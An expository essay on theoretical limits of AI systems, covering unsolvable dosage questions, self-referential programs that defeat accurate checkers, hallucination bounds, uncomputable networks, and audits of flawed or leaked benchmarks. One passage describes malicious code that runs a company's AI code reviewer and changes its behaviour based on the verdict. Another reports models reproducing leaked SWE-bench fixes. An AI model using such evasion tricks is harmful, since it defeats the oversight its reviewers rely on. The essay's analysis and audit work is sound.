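The last part shows that a system allowed to say "I don't know" can accept every wording and never be wrong. The user sets a time limit, and the system either finds a correct answer with a proof in that time or says "I don't know". It will find the answer whenever the rates differ and the limit is long enough, but if the rates are equal, it will say "I don't know" however long it has. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the limit is necessary, because a system that solved every question with unequal rates and abstained on the others without a limit would have to recognise every disguised tie.

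The dosage example makes the errors look more serious than they are. If the second rate is 511/1,024 and the system wrongly recommends 2 seconds of the second treatment, the patient receives 511/512 of the intended dose, about 0.2% too little. If the system takes a million steps to answer, the shortfall is less than one part in 10<sup>600,000</sup>, which no doctor could measure. The answer still counts as wrong because its durations are far from the correct ones. This is a weakness of the example more than of the theorem, since a tiny difference in inputs can matter elsewhere, such as when a rule sets a strict threshold.

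The proof shows how to write hard questions for any given system. If the system is written in the programming language MATLAB, these questions need be no more than 3,300 characters longer than the system's own program, and a trillion different ones fit within 3,312 extra characters. A language model's program, though, includes billions of parameters, so a question of this kind could fill a very large file. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, and that a system will typically fail on much shorter questions too. But a language model does not keep its arithmetic in a separate piece of code, so it is unclear what that part would be.

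They also argue that a human-level system must accept questions of any length, because it imitates people, and a person with a scrollbar could name the last digit of a string of any length. But the person succeeds by skipping to the end, which doesn't show that she could solve a dosage problem whose statement fills a library. A machine could imitate her by answering the easy long questions and declining the hard ones.

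A person would not always answer correctly however the question is worded, either. Faced with two programs that have returned the value 1/2 a million times, she would guess or say that she does not know. Bastounis and colleagues describe "I don't know" as how human intelligence deals with the paradox. A machine that imitates a careful person would abstain on these questions, and the theorem does not imply that it must ever give a false answer. Their slogan that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility is therefore weaker than it sounds.

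In 2024, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude dosage questions. All three chatbots solved one question and got another wrong. They also misjudged a different proposed solution, even when they had a correct one to compare it with. These examples illustrate the paradox but do not test it, because chatbots can fail such questions for many other reasons.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

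Panigrahy and Sharan prove a theorem about systems that people trust. Their claim is more modest than that of Lucas and Penrose, who held that human insight surpasses every machine. The theorem starts with a task, such as determining whether programs stop, and a system that either solves a given case or outputs "don't know".

Here, a system is accurate if it makes no false claims. By this definition, unlike the usual one, a system that says "don't know" to everything is accurate. A system that makes random choices is accurate only if every answer it could give is correct.

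A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may base this assumption on a proof, tests or both, and it may be wrong, for example because their tests were incomplete. An accurate system may also go untrusted because nobody can establish its accuracy.

A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving each case for which a person has a provably correct solution, so a single such case that it can never solve disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

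Their first task is program verification. A program is well-behaved if it stops on every input, and the system, A, examines a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program that follows these instructions:

1. Run A on the text of this program.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
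3. Otherwise, output 0 and stop.

Each possible output of A leads to a different result.

| Output of A | What the program does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| "well-behaved" | loops forever | false claim |
| "not well-behaved" | stops | false claim |
| "don't know" | stops | no false claim |

An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know", and the program then stops. A person who assumes that A is accurate can work this out without running anything. The program loops only if A declares it well-behaved, which would make that declaration false. Since A makes no false claims, the program must be well-behaved. A cannot output this conclusion, however good its reasoning, because doing so would make the program loop.

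In Turing's proof, the checker had to give a verdict on every program, so it had to be wrong about one of them. Here A can stay accurate by abstaining, but then it fails to match the people who trust it.

The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. Instead of running A, the program receives a second program P and a trace, which is a complete record of A's steps as it examines P. If the trace is valid and ends with A declaring P well-behaved, the program runs P on the same pair of inputs and outputs the result with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, the program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found P to be well-behaved. But suppose some valid trace ended with A declaring this program itself well-behaved. Given its own text and that trace, the program would have to output "Not" followed by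 its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A can never declare the program well-behaved, whatever random choices A makes.

A related proof deals with finite tasks. It uses a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within a fixed number of steps, *T*. The program stops only if A answers that it will not. If A gave that answer early, the program would stop within the limit and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps. A person who trusts A to be accurate can see that the program will not stop in time, because stopping in time would make A wrong. If *T* is 10<sup>15</sup> and A performs a billion steps per second, A needs more than 11 days to reach a conclusion that the person can reach in a few lines of reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan translate this into a question about whether any path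 connects two points in a finite network. They prove a similar result for planning, where the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal or to show that none exist.

They also extend the theorem to other questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. For that case they assume that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

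### Calibrated systems

To let a system A express doubt, Panigrahy and Sharan replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If A outputs "halts" with some probability *p* above zero for a given program and input, the program's chance of halting on that input must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to "does not halt". They prove that for every calibrated A that always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which A always abstains. This program repeatedly runs A on the question of whether the program itself will halt, to estimate whether the chance of a given answer exceeds a threshold. People who assume that A is calibrated can prove that the program will probably halt.

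Even with its margin of 0.25, the rule is stricter than ordinary calibration because the probability must be roughly right for each program separately, not just on average over a group. A system with only ordinary calibration could be wrong about the special program and still keep its averages correct, so the theorem does not force it to abstain.

### A person in the system's place

In the simplest version of the proof, a person or a second machine can learn that the program stops by running it, without trusting A. In the version with traces, running the program is not enough, because it has infinitely many possible inputs. The person must then assume that A is accurate, but a second machine could make the same assumption and give the same proof. The theorem therefore separates A from anyone who can reason about it from outside, including other machines.

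The person's proof also depends on her assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate and declares the three-step program well-behaved, the program loops forever, and her conclusion that it stops is false. She has proved only that the program stops if A is accurate. The theorem does not prevent a machine like A from proving this conditional statement, though A may not use it to output "well-behaved". The same condition was the difficulty for Lucas and Penrose. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid it by making trust an explicit assumption, which keeps their theorem rigorous but makes it less surprising.

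The same argument applies when a person, Alice, takes the place of A. A program asks her whether it will stop, loops forever if she says yes, and stops if she says anything else. If Alice never makes false claims, she cannot say yes, so a friend who trusts her can prove that the program will stop. By the definition, Alice is not a human-level reasoner at this task. People are generally not accurate in the required sense, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge a long line of research showing that human reasoning is error-prone and limited by people's resources. They say they do not aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

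They defend their definition with an analogy to chess. If most human players could easily and provably solve certain positions that a supposedly human-level system struggled with, the system would arguably lack some part of human cognition. The analogy is imperfect because a chess position is the same for every player, while the three-step program refers to one particular system and may be easy for another. A closer comparison is a position that changes as soon as one particular player names the winning move. Failing to solve it would reveal little about that player's skill.

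Developers could train a new version of A to recognise the program that defeated the old one. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that another self-referring program would then defeat the new version, just as every improved halting checker fails on some new case. But each improvement might still be useful, and the remaining case may not matter to any user.

The theorem also depends on all three definitions being absolute. Under them, a system that makes one false claim in a billion is not accurate, and a system that misses one provable case is not human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan state that looser definitions, under which a system could have all three properties, might still be useful in many applications. They describe their result as worst-case and accept that a system "could still solve a vast number of interesting instances".

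They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call an AI system to examine themselves may be plausible once such systems have general-purpose abilities. An attacker might write malicious code that runs a copy of a company's AI code reviewer and behaves differently depending on the verdict. The theorem shows that an accurate reviewer must sometimes abstain on code of this kind. The company could reject any code on which the reviewer abstains. It would lose some harmless programs, and how many would depend on the code people submit.

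## Limits on what can be learned from data

A system that learns from examples can fail on an otherwise easy question because its inputs lack the information needed to answer it. Suppose 100 patients have identical medical records, and 70 of them respond to a drug. A predictor that uses only the records cannot distinguish them. If it always predicts a response, it is right about 70 of them. If it predicts a response at random with probability *q*, it is right on average in 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) of cases, which is never more than 70%. The irreducible error for these patients is therefore 30%. When records differ, the irreducible error is the average, over all patients, of the probability of the less likely outcome given the patient's record.

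When patients have identical data and each has a 70% chance of the same outcome, a system can't improve its accuracy by declining to predict for some of them, because the chance for the rest is still 70%. A calibrated system can still report that 70% chance, which may be all a doctor needs.

Data from more patients of the same kind improves predictions only up to a point. If a hospital has seen five of them, there is about a 16% chance that most of the five did not respond. A system trained on those five would then predict "no response" and be right only 30% of the time. With 500 patients this mistake is very unlikely, but even with five million the system would be wrong about 30% of new patients.

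Measuring something new about each patient can lower the irreducible error, which adding more patients cannot do. Suppose a genetic test shows that 60 of the 100 patients carry a certain variant, and that 57 of these respond, compared with 13 of the other 40. Predicting "response" for carriers and "no response" for the rest is now correct for 57 + 27 = 84 patients, so the irreducible error has fallen from 30% to 16%. The word *irreducible* is therefore slightly misleading. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) defines the quantity as the smallest error possible "for the given feature vector", meaning the measurements the classifier receives.

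Extra measurements lower the best possible error, but the system needs more cases to get near it. Ten yes-or-no measurements divide patients into as many as 1,024 groups, so 5,000 patients would leave only about five per group, and chance could mislead the system again.

### Estimating the irreducible error

Knowing the irreducible error of a task would let developers see whether a system with an 8% error rate could still improve. Calculating it exactly requires the full distribution of inputs and answers, and *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) describes this calculation as almost always intractable for real tasks. With photographs, for example, nobody can count how often each answer occurs for identical images, because hardly any two are identical.

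One way to estimate the irreducible error is to compare inputs that are similar but not identical. In *Learning to Benchmark*, Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) do this from training data without first building the best classifier. They prove that if the distribution of each class is smooth enough, the mean squared error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. Ten times as many examples would therefore cut the estimate's typical error to about a third. But this smoothness assumption is hard to check for images with thousands of pixels.

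*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* uses generative models trained on standard image datasets to produce synthetic versions whose irreducible error can be computed. Some leading classifiers trained on the synthetic images came very near that limit. This is good evidence that current training methods can get close to the limit on similar data, but weaker evidence about the original photographs, because the synthetic copies may be easier or harder to classify.

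A third approach estimates the irreducible error from uncertain labels alone, without using the inputs. Suppose ten people label each of three pictures as a cat or a dog, and they split 10–0, 9–1 and 6–4. If these splits reflect the true probabilities, the irreducible error is the average of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, or about 17%. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) develops such an estimator and compares its results with the best classifiers on benchmark datasets. A classifier whose test error fell clearly below the estimate would be suspicious. Noise in the labels biased the estimates, but a modified estimator corrected this. Disagreement among people may show only that they find a picture hard, so a system that picks up details they miss could have a lower error than the estimate suggests.

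These methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the correct value. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) compared seven estimators on six image and text datasets and still called such evaluation "a fundamentally challenging problem". So for most real tasks, a claim that the remaining errors are irreducible is an educated guess.

### No free lunch

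Even when the inputs fully determine the answer, a learner has to predict the answer for inputs it has never seen. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does this better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The mathematician David Wolpert published the best-known version of the theorem in 1996.

A small case shows why. Three yes-or-no measurements give eight possible inputs. A learner has seen the correct answers to five of them and must predict the other three. Nothing in the five answers restricts the rest, so there are eight possible ways to complete the problem. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right in one of these ways, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. On average it gets

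(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5

out of three, the same as tossing a coin. The calculation does not depend on how the learner chose its predictions, so the most elaborate neural network does no better than a method that always predicts "no".

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. If they were, a picture of a seven and the same picture with one pixel changed would have unrelated labels. In handwriting, similar pictures tend to have similar labels, so a learner that expects this does well. The same learner would fail at deciding whether the number of black pixels is even, because changing a single pixel always changes the answer. Every learner needs some assumption about the problem, and the theorem rules out only one that succeeds without any. I think the theorem therefore explains why no number of examples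 can by itself justify a prediction about an unseen case, but does not show that machines cannot learn to read.

In some real problems, the possible answers are almost equally likely. For example, a person's name, her profession and other people's birthdays reveal almost nothing about her own birthday, so a learner that has not seen the date can do little better than guess.

### Judging a text and producing one

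Kalai and colleagues used this kind of fact to show why a language model that has only been pretrained will produce falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Their main step is to turn the model into a test that accepts a text if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise. They prove that if this test makes many mistakes, the model must produce many errors.

Suppose that there are *E* plausible but false texts and *V* valid ones. The judge takes a test in which half the texts come from the distribution of real, valid text and half are false texts picked evenly at random. It accepts a text if the model's probability of producing it exceeds 1/*E*. The theorem is

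error rate of the model ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *m* is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration in the sense of matching the statistics of text.

In an invented world of 1,000 people, every text states one person's birthday, and people write about everyone equally often. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training text covers only 800 people. The model produces each of the 800 statements in that text with probability 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% of probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, which gives each a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

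| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Share of the test that the judge gets wrong | 0.1, because it rejects the 200 unseen true statements, a fifth of the valid half |
| *V*/*E* | Valid texts divided by false ones | 1,000/364,000, or about 0.003 |
| *δ* | Gap between how often the model produces texts that the judge accepts and how often such texts occur in real text | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

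The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, since one in 365 of its guesses is right by luck.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false text. Each such text makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as much, which gives the factor of 2. The second is rejecting a valid text. A calibrated model must produce rejected texts about as often as they occur in real text. The valid ones have a total probability of at most *V*/*E*, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so the remaining probability of rejected texts must go to false ones.

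A model can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. If it only repeated the 800 known statements, it would never be wrong, but its *δ* would be 0.2, which is large enough that the theorem would not imply any errors. Pretraining discourages this solution because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each real text. A model that gave zero probability to a true statement about one of the other 200 people would incur an infinite penalty when that statement came up. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if *δ* is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all accepted texts by the same factor would reduce the average penalty. Training that can make this simple adjustment should therefore end with a small *δ*.

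A model can also do badly because it is of the wrong type. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. If a sentence begins with "She" or "He" and later reaches "completely out of", such a model cannot use the first word to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it is wrong half the time, whatever probabilities it uses. This error is irreducible for a model limited to two words, but a model that uses the whole sentence avoids it.

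### Facts that appear once

The example assumes that 200 people are missing from the training text. Nobody has a list of what is missing from real text, but Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the share of items seen so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

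Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays in random order, and 200 of them are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The last mention has a 20% chance of being one of those 200, and therefore about someone new to the reader. The next mention is in almost the same position, so it also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts without a pattern. In their model, the right answer to each question is picked at random, independently of all the others, and some training texts may say "I don't know" instead of giving it. Let *s* be the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's hallucination rate is at least

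*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The 20% in the summary is rounded up slightly. For a calibrated model, the formula gives about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million, because the third term is nearly 12 percentage points in the smaller case. But 20% is nearly right when *N* is large, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve a rate of about *s*, and describe an efficient procedure that does so.

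The number of facts the model saw only once indicates how many questions will concern facts it never saw. The result does not imply that the model gets those facts it saw once wrong, since it may remember them perfectly well. The percentages are based on mentions, so a celebrity whose birthday appears in thousands of articles counts far more than someone with a single obituary.

Country capitals all appear many times, so *s* is about zero and the formula gives no lower limit, which fits the observation that models rarely get them wrong. The formula fits references to books and articles less well, since authors and publishers repeat them in many places and *s* should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor internal representation of titles causes these errors. They also cite follow-up experiments that largely support the predicted link between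 hallucinations, one-off facts and calibration.

The theorem applies to models before later training. In that training, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, which makes it poorly calibrated in the sense of *δ*, so the theorem no longer guarantees errors. Kalai and colleagues partly blame tests that reward guessing for the hallucinations that remain. Later training cannot make the model's answers about these birthdays correct unless it supplies the missing dates. Looking up a date works if somebody has recorded it, because the lookup gives the model a new input.

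### Good networks that no training procedure can find

Neural networks are programs with many adjustable parameters, used in language models and most image recognition. Classical theorems show that such networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. However, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for some problems a suitable network exists but no training procedure can find it, however much data is available.

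Researchers have studied how to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in fast magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Many images fit the measurements, so a standard method picks one that minimises a sum of absolute values, which favours images that a few numbers can describe. The neural network's task is to produce that image from the measurements. Its training data describe the scanner and the measurements to any precision the training procedure requires, but never exactly.

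Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the theorem for any whole number *K* of at least 3. There is a class of such problems for which accurate networks exist, but what training can achieve depends on the accuracy required:

- To *K* digits, no training procedure works for the whole class, and one that makes random choices cannot guarantee a chance of success above 50%.
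- To *K* − 1 digits, a procedure exists, but no limit on the amount of training data is sufficient for every problem.
- To *K* − 2 digits, a procedure exists that needs only a fixed number of training examples, which can be as low as one.

The dosage problem of Bastounis and colleagues, in which the right solution uses only the faster treatment, is a small example of this. It is easy to write one network that always outputs "2 seconds of the first" and another that always outputs "2 seconds of the second". One of them is right, but a training procedure given only approximate rates may be unable to determine which, though choosing at random would give it an even chance.

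Colbrook and his co-authors also trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples of a small problem. When the theorem ruled out an error of 0.1 or less, the networks' errors were about 0.30 and 0.26. When it ruled out 0.001 or less, they were about 0.0030 and 0.0026. Making the input data about a million times more precise barely changed these errors. The results agree with the theorem, but they also show that the failure can be small. In both cases the errors were about three times the level ruled out, so if *K* is 6 the networks may be wrong by only a few millionths. The theorem matters in practice when someone needs the digit that the networks can't reach.

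Training does work under extra conditions. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint version of the 2022 paper, gives one such condition, which roughly requires that two different images of the expected type never produce nearly the same measurements. Suitably designed MRI sampling satisfies it with high probability. The paper constructs networks whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by noise and by how well the image fits the expected type. These networks are also stable, so a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the reconstructed image.

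*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that, for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the network's layout in advance produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate, stable networks exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the parameters that minimise the training error of a certain small network. This is less limiting than it sounds, because very different parameters can give almost the same outputs, and the paper notes that its theorem does not prevent an algorithm from approximating the function itself.

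### Systems that no amount of data reveals

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, an ocean current or a heartbeat. Researchers who do not know the rule can record many states, each paired with the state one step later, and try to learn the system's long-term behaviour from these pairs. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) proves that for some classes of system this cannot work reliably with any amount of data.

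The Koopman operator describes how measurements of a system change over time. If *F* takes a state *x* to the next state, and *g* is a measurable quantity such as temperature, the operator turns *g*(*x*) into *g*(*F*(*x*)), the same measurement one step later. Its spectrum is a set of numbers that describe how patterns in the system grow, fade or oscillate. Each step multiplies a pattern with the number *λ* by approximately *λ*. If *λ* is 0.9, the pattern loses about a tenth of its strength every step.

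The theorem covers two classes of system, one on a disk and one on an interval. For each class, no sequence of algorithms that uses more and more data converges to the correct spectrum for every system. If the algorithms make random choices, their probability of converging is at most 50% for some systems. Both limits hold however precise the measurements are.

The proof constructs a system on which a given algorithm fails. At any stage, the algorithm has used only finitely many observations. Once its estimate settles near one spectrum, the mathematician alters the system at places the algorithm has not yet observed, so that all the data still fit but the spectrum is very different. She runs the algorithm until its estimate moves to the new spectrum, then alters the system again. The changes become small enough that the systems approach a final system, on which the algorithm's estimate never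 settles.

"No amount of data" needs qualifying, because Colbrook and colleagues also show that the spectrum of any continuous system in their setting can be found by taking three limits in sequence. The first lets the number of observations grow without limit while everything else stays fixed, the second increases the number of quantities measured, and the third refines the precision of the estimate. No general rule can merge these into one process in which everything grows together, because the behavior of some systems becomes apparent arbitrarily slowly. An engineer with a finite dataset therefore has no general way to know when to move from one stage to the next.

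Prior knowledge can make the problem solvable in a single process. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges and computes a bound on its own error when the system is known to preserve volume, as an idealised frictionless system does, and there is a known bound on how far apart the rule can send two nearby states. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, learning depends on an assumption that the data alone cannot supply.

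They tested their methods on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. For 2012 to 2020, they forecast whether each area would have an ice concentration above 15%. At lead times of two to six months, their method was more accurate than IceNet, a deep learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physics-based model. It trained in under a second on a laptop, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor. Good forecasts for a particular system are therefore possible despite an impossibility theorem for a whole class of systems.

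Colbrook and colleagues write that the failures are "not rare edge cases", since they arise in widely studied classes of systems. But the theorem does not show how many systems in such a class cause a given algorithm to fail, and there may be few. The 50% is a limit on an algorithm's chance of success with the worst systems, so it does not mean that learning fails on half of all systems. They suggest more tentatively that the results may help explain hallucinations, based on an analogy between a chatbot that adds one word at a time and a chaotic system in which small differences grow with every step. However, chaos is not needed to explain why a chatbot invents a birthday when the date was never in its training text.

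## Audits of the tests themselves

These theorems don't give the error rate of a particular system, so developers estimate it with a benchmark. The estimate can be wrong even if the benchmark's questions are exactly the kind people ask. The benchmark may have too few questions, its answer key may contain errors, or its questions may have been in the system's training data.

### Sampling error

A system that answers 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 90%, but another draw would give a slightly different figure. If the true accuracy is *p* and the tester draws *n* questions independently, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

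√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true accuracy, which gives a margin of about 1.9 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula breaks down for a system that makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which generalises the earlier result that a perfect score on 1,000 questions rules out only error rates above about 0.3%. For *n* questions, the limit is the error rate *e* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

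(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

Some prominent tests are much smaller than that. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Two are public, and scores normally rest on the other 41, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives scores of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which match 40 and 37 correct answers out of 41. Even with only one error in 41, an exact calculation allows a true error rate of up to about 13%.

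The gap between the two models is also weak evidence that Astra is better. Both took the same test, so only the problems that one solved and the other missed help to compare them. Given their totals, those problems must have split 3–0 or 4–1 in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be like a coin toss. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and five tosses split at least as unevenly as 4–1 even more often.

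### Wrong answer keys

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong, a figure that *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites. Northcutt's team used a method called confident learning, in which a program learns from the labels and then flags those that differ from its confident predictions. People then checked the flagged labels.

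Confident learning can miss most label errors. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven annotators spent about two years reviewing a collection of scanned documents. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages, while confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and caught at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. Confident learning relies on a model trained on the same labels it is supposed to check. If the people who labelled the documents repeatedly made the same mistake, the model learns that mistake as a rule and has no basis for flagging it.

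When the answer key is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses a point. If 40 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system scores 960. A system that has memorised parts of the key could answer 940 of the other 960 questions correctly and repeat 30 of the key's wrong answers. It would score 970 and beat the perfect system, although at least 50 of its answers would be wrong. ArabicMMLU, which presents a set of exam questions in Arabic, puts the highest practically achievable score on the test at about 96% because of such errors. A score of 99% on that test would therefore be suspicious.

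*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looked for wrong labels in tests of reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A question that strong test-takers miss and weak ones get right may have a wrong answer key. Of the questions Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Builders of new benchmarks often copy old ones, so a wrong label can survive in tests whose makers never saw the original source.

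Checking every question takes a lot of work, so many auditors start with the ones that strong models get wrong. *Jais 3* did this for 15 Arabic test sets and had three other models review each candidate. It removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), with rates for individual sets ranging from 0.6% to 18.2%. This method mainly finds errors that lower the strong models' scores. If the models all give the same wrong answer as the key, they are marked correct and nobody reviews the question, so scores corrected this way are likely to be somewhat too high.

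*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a more carefully selected set of medical questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know which group a question came from. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, still rejected them for 125 of the 136 questions that the auditor had flagged. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points, and the only change in the ranking was between two models that had been tied.

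The auditor in that study was a language model, which makes some of its judgments hard to interpret. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same answer, and the auditor judged that answer correct in 45 cases. In those cases, the answer key may be wrong, or the models and the auditor may all have learned the same mistake from similar training texts.

Human checks help, but they often cover few cases. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit of a test of medical calculations flagged 279 of 1,047 answers as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven of these cases at that stage and agreed with the audit on all seven. Even if the seven were a random sample, up to about 35% of the flagged answers could still be false alarms, at 95% confidence.

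### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 problems, each based on a real bug report from a public software project. A model receives the report and the code and must write a fix. It solves the problem only if the changed code passes all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three engineers reviewed each candidate.

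OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 consistently solved those, their tests accept at least one solution, but they may also accept bad ones.

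In 49 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests required details that a correct fix does not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a differently named function failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other problems.

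OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but after auditing that test too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, though neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

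The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the entire set, which gives a lower estimate, with 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they also count tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. That was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. Without these tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23%.

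The best models had raised their pass rate on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks, because passing every sound task would give a score of only about 70%. Lenient tests could account for many of those points. Lucky guesses and prior knowledge of the answers are other possible explanations.

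### Leaked questions

Test questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because both the bug reports and the fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of this name had probably been introduced around version 4.1 of the software, and it added the parameter.

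OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 turns to elicit details they could have learned only in training. Because GPT-5 was given the official solution, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints in its questions. All three models reproduced the official fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Gemini produced both the description and the fix when given only a problem's identification number.

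Such a test can show that a model has seen a problem, but not how much this raised its score, since the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that fails to recite the answer may still have seen the problem and learned how to solve it.

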